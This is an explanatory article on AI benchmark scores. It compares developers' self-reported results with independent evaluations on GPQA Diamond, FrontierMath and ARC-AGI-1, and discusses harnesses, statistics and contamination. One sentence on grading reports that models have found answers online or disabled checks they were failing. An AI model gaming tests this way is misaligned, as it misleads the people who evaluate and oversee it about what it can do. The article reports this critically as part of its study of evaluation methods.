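# AI developers' benchmark claims and independent evaluation: what reported scores show about human-level ability

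## How a benchmark score is produced, and who reports it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks can be multiple-choice science questions, mathematics problems, visual puzzles or bugs to fix in real software. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic announce each new model with a table of benchmark scores. They measure most of these scores themselves and often present them as showing human-level or expert-level ability. Scores that developers measure and publish for their own models are called self-reported, to distinguish them from the results of independent evaluations, which other organizations run and publish. Between 2023 and 2026, self-reported and independent scores agreed closely on some benchmarks and differed widely on others.

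Benchmark results have influenced funding as well as opinion. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-to-text test from the US Defense Department's research agency, on which leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. According to the magazine, that result helped cause a long funding shortage, and a neural network ended it in 2012 by winning the image benchmark ImageNet by a wide margin. This account is surely too simple, but few researchers would dispute the importance of the ImageNet result.

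### Why developers publish scores

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, a newspaper report on the company's stock-market prospectus. A company that relies this heavily on new models has to win its customers again every few months. On launch day, hardly anyone outside the company has used the new model, so a table of scores is the quickest comparison it can offer. Investors also pay attention to how models compare. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, links the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical quality. That is one commentator's interpretation, and practical quality is not the same as a benchmark score.

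The researchers these companies hope to hire also see the scores. *Benchmarking Culture*, written by a machine-learning researcher with nearly 25 years in the field, argues that the discipline has no foundation beyond evaluation and that its members convince one another by demonstrating results on shared data. A high score is therefore both advertising and the field's ordinary form of evidence.

### From question to headline

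Google published a note on its methods, *Model Evaluation* (2026), with its May 2026 model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. For OSWorld-Verified, a test in which a model operates a computer through its screen, Google computed the score itself, according to the note. It averaged five runs with one attempt per run, set the screen to 1080p and allowed at most 100 steps. Someone had to choose each of these settings, and other choices came before and after them.

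The developer first decides which benchmarks to run, and which version of each. A score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, may cover 5,000 questions, a sample of 500, or only the hardest level. If the announcement gives only the benchmark's general name, readers cannot tell what the score measures, even if it is accurate. On an old benchmark, the top scores may be so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good models from better ones, which evaluators call saturation.

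The developer also controls the training data. That data may contain test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train on text from the web and public benchmarks are on the web. A model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The usual remedy is a held-out set of test problems whose answers the developer has not seen. Keeping the questions secret is difficult, because an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a way to keep them secret when testing one of Google's smaller models. The test runs inside a sealed computing environment, where Google cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

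A score also depends on which version of a model was tested. One product name can cover several versions, and a developer can test one that customers cannot buy, or cannot buy yet. Google's note gives the exact identifier of the model, which it tested with default settings. Outside evaluators have fewer versions to choose from. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, leaves out models that developers keep for internal use because it cannot run them. When anyone may download and host a model, the score can also depend on the host. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter describes hosting companies that cut answers short or returned errors, which lowered the scores. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) treats reported performance as a joint property of the model, the prompt, the test software and possibly the computing environment.

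That test software is called the harness, or by some writers the scaffold. It includes the prompts, tools and memory around the model, and the loop that feeds results back to it. Whoever runs the test chooses the harness. On a multiple-choice test, the harness is just a prompt template and a method of extracting the answer, but even these vary. In a post comparing four public code libraries for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, Epoch AI found that default temperatures, which control the randomness of a model's answers, ranged from 0 to 1. When it varied prompts and temperatures on one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though chance could explain that difference on so few questions. In the same post, Epoch AI ranks the harness as the largest single influence on performance in tasks where a model works through many steps with tools.

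*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports much bigger swings in scores on simple questions. It tested 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 setups, all of kinds used in published work. One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. The choice that mattered most was whether to read the answer from the model's written text or from the probability it assigned to each option. Gemma4-31b scored 88% under the ordinary reference setup, so its low scores come from setups that suit it badly and don't suggest that its usual score is inflated. The ranking also changed with the setup, and four of the 12 models came first under at least one, including mixtral-8x7b, which was 11th under the reference setup. Two of the four led in only one setup each, one by a single question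 and the other by three. Models next to each other in the ranking were tied or one question apart on the questions where neither model's result changed with the setup, so their order came almost entirely from questions where the setup could change the result.

A developer knows how to prompt its own model and has a strong incentive to find the best settings. Evaluators call the search for suitable prompts and settings elicitation. It is legitimate, since a test with an unsuitable prompt reveals little about what a model can do, but it can become fitting the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governments and government bodies, recommends tuning prompts and settings on one part of the questions and reporting the score on the rest, typically 20–30%, which nobody looked at during tuning. It lists failure to do this among the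 most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. According to Google's note, the company reports Terminal-Bench 2.1 results only with the benchmark's default harness. For the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, it used an internal version of its own harness, Antigravity, so an outsider would struggle to repeat the test exactly.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, which the tester often sets through a "reasoning effort" level. NAAIMES notes that more of it generally raises the score and the cost, especially in areas such as advanced mathematics. The tester can also use compute on repeated attempts. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time, independently on each try. With one attempt, it earns 60% of the mark on average. With majority voting, the tester samples many answers and submits the most common one (developers write cons@64 for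 64 samples). Five samples raise the figure to at least 68%. If the rule instead gives credit when any of the five is right, the figure is 99%. All three figures describe the same model and could appear in a table under the same benchmark's name.

The method of grading also affects scores. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, so Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Some benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers, and changing that model can change the score. Graders also have to watch for cheating, since models have found answers online or disabled checks they were failing.

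The developer then decides which results to publish. A company could run forty benchmarks and publish only the best fifteen without stating anything false. It also chooses which rival results to show beside its own. In Google's table, some figures come from Google, some from public leaderboards and some from a benchmark's creators, while the figures for rival models are by default those the rivals reported themselves. Two numbers side by side may therefore come from different harnesses. Google discloses this, and it uses the rivals' results at maximum reasoning effort where it can find them, which favours the rivals. The chart alone doesn't show any of these details.

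### How much of a score is chance

Even with every setting fixed, a score contains luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, so that another draw of equal difficulty would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For questions marked simply right or wrong, with a score p (as a fraction) on n questions, it is

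SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A model that scores 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 74.5% to 85.5%. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would fall to 0.9 points.

Comparing two models is harder because both scores contain chance error. In this example, a rival would need to lead by about seven points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The required lead falls to about five points if the analyst compares the models question by question and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. This comparison requires each model's result on every question, which a table of averages does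 not contain.

Running the test several times reduces only the error that comes from the model's changing answers, not the error that comes from which questions are on the test. In Miller's worked example, no number of repeats removes more than two-thirds of the variance, the square of the standard error. The standard error formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one the formula gave. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the standard method usually understates the uncertainty badly on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model answers all 30 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

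Announcements often omit error bars. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, finds that when companies do include them, the bars nearly always extend one standard error to each side, which corresponds to about 68% confidence. Readers tend to assume that the true score almost certainly lies within the bars. These bars also don't account for the choice of harness or the decision about which results to publish.

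### What outside evaluators do

An outside evaluator repeats much of the same process but makes its own choices. Epoch AI applies the same documented settings to every model, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and publishes the full record of answers for most of the tests it runs. It is funded mainly by philanthropic grants. Benchmark authors and commercial firms also run leaderboards. Governments are involved too, though NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency in early 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The agency has since started a programme that tests models on data that is new to them, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

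Outside evaluators also make mistakes, especially with a new model whose hosting still has bugs. NAAIMES therefore advises them to check early on that their results roughly match the developer's, and to investigate large gaps. This is sensible, but evaluators who look for errors mainly when their figure disagrees with the developer's will tend to end up closer to the developer's figure. Agreement between the two is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent measurements.

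### Reproducing a score and interpreting it

Whether another evaluator would get the same score depends on the settings, the model version and the size of the chance error. It is a separate question whether the score supports a claim about human-level ability, which depends on what the test measures and which people the developer compared the model with. If a benchmark is contaminated, every evaluator who runs it may get the same high score, even though that score overstates what the model can do with new problems. Conversely, an outside evaluator with a poor harness sometimes fails to reproduce a score that reflected real ability.

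A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results carry over to ordinary use. A claim about human-level ability needs both, along with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. If 30 graduate students with half an hour and no reference books average 70%, a model that scores 80% has done better than those students under those conditions. This doesn't show whether it would do better than specialists with a library and a week. NAAIMES also calls for baselines to be statistically robust, and 30 students is a small sample.

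Only some tasks can become test questions. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmark tasks are mostly well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In much paid work, by contrast, one task runs into the next, workers have to consult other people, the goal shifts halfway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

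## GPQA Diamond: company and outside scores mostly agree

Nearly all the leading developers report a score on GPQA Diamond, and several outside organizations have run it on the same models. The benchmark has 198 four-option science questions, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard page from a commercial testing firm, reprints a sample question. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model has to pick an energy difference large enough to tell them apart clearly. By the uncertainty principle, the shorter-lived state's energy is uncertain by a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. A physicist who remembers the principle needs a minute or two, but someone from another field may not know what to search for.

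David Rein and colleagues built that difference into the test when they created it. They had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write questions in their own fields. Another specialist in the same field tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a further specialist tried the new version. Then three skilled people from other fields tried it with free use of the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the main set has 448 questions and that these outsiders averaged 34% despite spending more than half an hour on each question. The Diamond subset contains the questions that the specialists did well on and at most one of the three outsiders answered correctly. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

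### Eight models, measured twice

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the published scores for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
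| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

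For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap by the standard error of its own score. GPT-5's gap is about half a standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time (a p-value of 0.59). None of the eight p-values is close to falling below 0.05, the threshold for statistical significance, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare.

That conclusion is probably right about large overstatements, but the table's Mistral row doesn't compare a company's own score with an outside one. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The 2.7-point gap in that row is therefore between two outside measurements, and it is almost as wide as the largest gap for any developer.

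Of the other seven reported scores, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. If reported scores were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch AI's, a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in eight. A t-test on the seven gaps, which also accounts for their size, gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is some evidence of a small, consistent difference that eight separate tests could not show.

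The difference may come from Epoch AI's method rather than from the developers. Its strict rule on answer formats can only lower its scores, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison would not reveal a bias of this kind. Vals AI measured GPT-5 at 85.6%, Grok 4 at 88.1%, Llama 4 Maverick at 69.4% and Qwen 3 at 70.2%. All four scores are within a point of the developer's figure, and the average gap is 0.2 points. Llama 4 Maverick, which has the widest developer gap in Epoch AI's table, is 0.4 points from Meta's figure in Vals AI's run. This suggests that Epoch AI's setup causes at least part of the difference, though four models are too few to be sure.

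Two other models are harder to compare. Vals AI lists Opus 4.1 at 76.3% with extended reasoning and 70.0% without it, and Epoch AI's table does not specify which mode Anthropic's 74.9% refers to. Vals AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.8%, below Google's 86.4%, but it tested a version labelled experimental. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user also reported scores 3 to 4 points below Google's and asked how the company had run the test. A single forum post is weak evidence, and Epoch AI's score was within 1.6 points of Google's.

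### How much inflation the test could miss

The standard error for Grok 4 was 2.0 points, so its reported score would have had to exceed Epoch AI's by 3.9 points for the difference to be statistically significant. For DeepSeek R1, the standard error was 3.2 points and the threshold was 6.3. A developer could therefore have overstated its result by 8 to 12 questions without the difference being significant.

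Most of that standard error is irrelevant to whether a developer reported its score accurately. It comes from treating the 198 questions as a random sample from a larger pool, which makes sense for estimating how well a model answers hard science questions in general. But OpenAI and Epoch AI gave GPT-5 the same 198 questions, so if those questions happened to suit GPT-5, they raised both scores.

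A rough calculation for GPT-5 shows how much the number of runs matters. A single run at 84.5% would have a standard error of 2.6 points by the formula in the previous section, while Epoch AI reports 2.2. If Epoch AI used its usual 16 runs, the reduction came from averaging out the variation in the model's own answers. That variation would then be about 1.4 points for one run and 0.3 points for the average of 16. If OpenAI's figure came from a single run, chance could easily separate the two scores by almost 3 points. If OpenAI also averaged 16 runs, chance would be unlikely to separate them by more than about 1 point, slightly less than the actual gap of 1.2. Epoch AI's table omits the number of runs behind each score, so the published figures don't settle which case applies.

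Epoch AI notes that developers could inflate their scores by majority voting and finds no evidence that they did, but its test would often fail to detect the practice. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, reports that a majority vote over 64 samples raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0% and that of an early version, o1-preview, from 73.3% to 78.3%. With a standard error of three points, neither gain would be statistically significant.

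The comparison therefore rules out inflation of about ten points for these models, but not of one or two. It covers only one model per developer, and Epoch AI warns that its result may not carry over to other benchmarks. It also can't reveal contamination, because developers and outside evaluators use the same public questions.

### Prompts, token limits and reasoning effort

Company and outside scores on GPQA Diamond agree partly because testers have little to choose beyond the prompt and a few settings. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, and scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That difference of about 12 questions was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied over a similar range.

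So the experiment gives no reason to think any prompt was better than the others. It also shows how a developer could gain a few points from luck alone, by trying several setups once each and publishing the highest score. Evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs, which removes much of this noise. Epoch AI adds that older models were more sensitive to the wording of the prompt than current reasoning models.

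Other settings, such as a limit on reply length, can make a score much too low. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a paper about a different benchmark, ran GPQA Diamond for comparison and at first limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Gemini 3.1 Pro often ran out of space before it reached an answer. It scored 82 out of 198, or 41%, because 103 of its replies contained no readable answer and were marked wrong. Of the 95 readable replies, 86% were correct. The researchers noticed the problem and retried the affected questions, and the model got 78 of 90 right. Vals AI measured the preview version of the same model at 95.5%.

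Reasoning effort probably explains another large discrepancy. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, a page of documentation for evaluation code, lists GPT-5.1 at 65.2% in a run from December 2025, while Vals AI lists it at 86.6%. The two evaluators roughly agree on Gemini 3 Pro, at 92.9% and 91.7%. GPT-5.1 finished the institute's test in about two minutes and Gemini 3 Pro took 70, so GPT-5.1 most likely ran with little or no reasoning.

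These gaps are many times larger than any in Epoch AI's table, and in both cases the outside run produced the lower score. Someone who compared either score with the developer's might have suspected the developer of inflating its result, when the cause was a mismatch in settings.

### Little room left at the top

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the new model at 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.6%. The gap is about three of the test's 198 questions, or about one standard error (1.4 points for a score of 96%). OpenAI also reports the highest score at any effort level, which slightly favours lucky runs.

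Outside scores for this generation are as close to the published ones as they were for the 2025 models. The announcement and Vals AI's leaderboard have five models in common, and their figures differ by less than a point for each:

| Model | OpenAI's table (%) | Vals AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
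| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 93.2 |

The differences go in both directions and average close to zero, but they are large enough to change the order, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in one column and behind it in the other. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another commercial leaderboard, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on its "xhigh" effort setting and 96.1% on "max", so additional computation no longer makes a visible difference.

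Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. Epoch AI says that tests like GPQA, with text-only questions and easily graded answers that human experts can work out within several hours, are no longer useful. It recommends dropping at least one of those features, for instance by using longer tasks or output that is harder to grade.

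The true maximum may also be below 100%, because some of the questions are probably faulty. The specialists who checked a question could have reached the same wrong answer as its writer. If seven of the 198 official answers were wrong, for example, a scientist who made no mistakes would score 96.5%, half a point above GPT-6 Astra. A model could still score higher by guessing the writers' errors.

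*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used many models' answers to look for questions whose official answer might be wrong, and flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed. On these questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models converged on the same option, which was marked wrong. The paper suggests that this option was an unusually good decoy, which is what GPQA's writers were trying to produce, and does not treat the pattern as proof of error. Seven faulty questions would have mattered little when models scored 40% or 70%, but they would matter now because fewer than seven questions separate the leading models.

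### Who the human experts were

Three human scores are quoted alongside GPQA Diamond. The specialists who checked the questions for Rein and colleagues had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field, and they gave the official answer 65% of the time. The figure rises to 74% if clear mistakes that the specialists recognised in retrospect as their own are discounted. Both percentages cover all the questions the team collected, from which it later selected the Diamond set, but Artificial Analysis cites the 65% in its description of the 198 Diamond questions.

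The specialists' answers on the Diamond questions alone can't serve as a baseline either. Rein and colleagues kept a question only if both specialists had answered correctly, or if one had and the other had made a clear slip. This selection raises the specialists' score and lowers the score of people from other fields, whose wrong answers helped a question qualify. Measuring how experts perform on the Diamond set therefore requires testing new experts.

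For the launch of o1 in September 2024, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. It announced that o1 was the first model to beat them, with accuracy that "exceeds human PhD-level". A bar chart in the announcement shows the experts' score as 69.7%, and a press report reposted on the website Human Progress gives it as just under 70%. The UK AI Security Institute's page attributes the same 69.7% to the GPQA paper, but the number matches neither of that paper's main figures.

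OpenAI's announcement leaves out how many experts took part, how long they had and whether they could look anything up. These details might explain a slightly odd result. Questions selected because specialists had answered them correctly ought to be easier for other specialists, yet OpenAI's recruits scored only about five points higher than the original specialists had on the full, unselected set. The recruits may have had less time or less incentive to try hard, or they may have answered questions further from their own research. Any of these would make the human score too low for a fair comparison with o1, which ran at its maximum test-time compute.

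In 2024 such details could have changed the result. o1's 77.3% put it about eight points ahead of the experts, but Vals AI later measured the model at 73.2%, which would cut the lead to less than four. o1's scores also varied by subject, with 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI published no human scores by subject, so the announcement can't show whether o1 was better than chemists at chemistry. By September 2026 these doubts no longer affected whether the top model scored higher than the experts, because GPT-6 Astra's 96% was more than 20 points above all three human figures.

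### What "PhD-level" means on this test

A claim of PhD-level ability based on GPQA Diamond means that a model picks the right answer to short, self-contained science questions more often than specialists did. That is an achievement, because people with web access and half an hour per question mostly failed to answer them correctly. In the body of its o1 announcement, OpenAI limited the claim to "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve" and denied that the model was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

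Very little of a scientist's work looks like these questions, in which someone else has chosen the problem, supplied the necessary facts and listed the correct answer among four options. OpenAI's September 2026 table includes a test somewhat closer to the job, Terminal-Bench Science, in which a model has to carry out 70 research workflows on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, completed 22.4% of them. GPT-6 Astra completed 64.6%, a lead of 42 percentage points, although the two models were three questions apart on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI gives no human score for these workflows, so the results can't show how either model compares with a working scientist.

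## OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath: 25% announced, 10% measured

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and nearly all remain unpublished. Company and outside scores agreed on GPQA Diamond, but on FrontierMath, OpenAI's scores for two of its models were two and a half to three times as high as Epoch AI's.

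According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The original version had 300 problems in the first three tiers and 50 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in 2025, so the early scores for o3 and o3-mini cover only the first three tiers.

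A model answers by submitting a short Python function that returns the solution, which software can check. Most solutions are large integers or complicated expressions, so a model that guesses scores close to zero.

### Two scores for each model

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with a chart that showed it scoring 25.2% on FrontierMath and the best earlier model scoring 2.0%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reposted TechCrunch article, quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying on a livestream that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The model was not yet publicly available.

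Early in 2025 OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini. The company reported that at high reasoning effort o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool, and called the figure provisional. Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI released o3 in April, and Epoch AI published a score of about 10% within days. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, lists o4-mini, a newer small model, first with 15% to 19%, followed by o3-mini and then o3.

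OpenAI had also published lower figures. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online essay by an employee of the European AI Office, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that both announcements included one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more.

| Model | Tested by | Score | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | OpenAI | 25.2% | "Aggressive" test-time compute |
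| o3, December 2024 | OpenAI | 10% or less | Not known |
| o3-mini, early 2025 | OpenAI | Over 32% | Python tool, one attempt |
| o3-mini, early 2025 | OpenAI | 10% or less | Probably no tools |
| o3-mini, early 2025 | Epoch AI | 11% | Epoch AI's harness, with Python |
| o3, April 2025 | Epoch AI | About 10% | Epoch AI's harness, with Python |

Epoch AI's results therefore roughly match the lower scores that OpenAI had published itself. The higher score was the one that spread, and The Decoder's article mentions only the 25.2%. Comparing that score with the earlier models' 2% also favored o3, because the 2% presumably came from more ordinary settings. Even the lower score would have been up to five times that of o3's best predecessor, which is a large but less startling advance.

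### Why the scores differed

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's score might have been higher because it used a more powerful harness, more test-time compute or a different selection of problems. Epoch could only list possibilities because it had no part in OpenAI's runs. By April there was another possible explanation, since the o3 that OpenAI released was not the model it had announced. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because 15 points is about four standard errors with 180 problems in one test and 290 in the other.

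The 180 problems came from the November 2024 version of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI used 290 from the February 2025 version. Adding new problems, however hard, could not have lowered the score from 25% to 10% unless Epoch AI had also replaced some of the old ones. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained those 180, a model that solved the same 45 and failed every new problem would score 45/290, or 15.5%. Ten of the problems have since become public and fall outside the 290. Even if all ten were among the 45, the score would be 12%.

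The o3-mini results support the same conclusion. OpenAI reported that the model scored over 28% on the hardest tier, so a larger share of hard problems would not have lowered its overall score close to 11%.

The model did change, but that probably wasn't the main cause of the discrepancy either. OpenAI's December chart showed two scores for the same unreleased model, and they differed by about as much as OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores later did. Whatever caused that difference was enough to produce the whole discrepancy without any change of model.

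That leaves compute and the harness. More compute can mean more attempts, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) shows how much those can add. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run. When a problem counted as solved if any run got it right, GPT-5 reached 35% with two runs, 43% with eight and 46% with 32. The 46% is the most that any method of choosing among the 32 runs' answers could achieve, since a method such as majority vote can discard a correct answer. It is only 1.6 times the single-run score. The older o4-mini gained more, solving 33% of the problems at least once in 20 runs, about double its single-run score in April. The essay also cites OpenAI's score of 20% for o3-mini with eight tries.

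Repeated attempts alone would probably have fallen short of OpenAI's best results, because doubling a score of 10% gives only 20%. Access to Python doesn't explain the rest by itself, because Epoch AI's harness also let models run code. The remaining difference probably comes from how long the model could reason within one attempt. Glazer, who had the reasoning records from o3-mini's high-scoring run, described them as extremely long. The model checked its work, caught errors and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. Epoch AI capped each attempt at 100,000 tokens until November 2025, when it raised the limit tenfold.

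The token limit hardly affected GPT-5, which scored 25% under the old budget and 29% under the new one. It had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems, so at least part of the gain was chance. But a harness built for long reasoning can do more than raise the limit, such as prompting a model to keep checking its work. The published evidence isn't enough to separate the harness's effect from the effect of compute. Glazer was fairly sure that customers had no way to get the higher performance from o3-mini.

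### The same model on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 offers a second check on o3, with the advantage that the same outside organization, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tested both the announced and the released model. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The foundation runs the benchmark and keeps 100 semi-private puzzles for testing.

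ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two scores for the December model, which the foundation later called o3-preview. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. At the prices ARC Prize used, the cost rose from about $27 a puzzle to $4,560, while people had solved such puzzles for about $5 each. The post describes o3 as arguably approaching human-level performance on this kind of task, but denies that it is AGI.

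The released model did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium. In the medium run, the model returned no answer to seven puzzles, which counted as wrong, but seven more correct answers would have raised the score only to 60%. At high effort it answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize declined to treat this as a score because the model tended to return answers to easier puzzles first.

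OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview, with less test-time compute and adjusted for chat and product use. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said that the company had optimized it for cost, speed and everyday usefulness, and that benchmark results might differ. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. Developers are allowed to train on those puzzles, but ARC Prize never tested a version of o3-preview that hadn't, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they helped.

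This training may explain why the results differ slightly between the two benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the released model did about as well as the December preview had in its lower-scoring run. On ARC-AGI-1, its best complete result was 23 points below the preview's cheaper run. On both benchmarks, the o3 that customers got in April 2025 couldn't match the scores that had made the name famous.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

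Epoch AI first disclosed OpenAI's support for FrontierMath on the day OpenAI announced o3, when it added a line to its paper thanking the company. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published the following month, gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that was still unfinished and whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

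Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI had funded it and had exclusive access to it. Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and the institute admitted that it should have done so consistently. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, who said that six major contributors had told her they were unaware of OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most of them were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

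Whether OpenAI's access inflated the scores is a separate question from whether Epoch AI treated its contributors fairly. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, went further and wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't verify either statement. Even without training on a benchmark, a company can gradually fit its models to it by testing each experimental model on the same problems and keeping the methods that score best. McAleese's denial covers this practice, but the agreement, as Besiroglu described it, didn't prohibit it.

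The scores are evidence against the simplest suspicion, that the model had memorized the solutions. If it had, it would not have needed enormous compute to produce them, and it would have done well at ordinary settings too. OpenAI's own lower score for the December model was 10% or less. The released o3 and o3-mini also scored about 10% on a set of problems to which OpenAI had most of the solutions. (Epoch AI labels this set "private", meaning only that it is not public.) OpenAI is also unlikely to have made heavy use of the problems for o3, because barely six weeks passed between the benchmark's launch and the announcement. Glazer said he believed that OpenAI had reported its results accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for them until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

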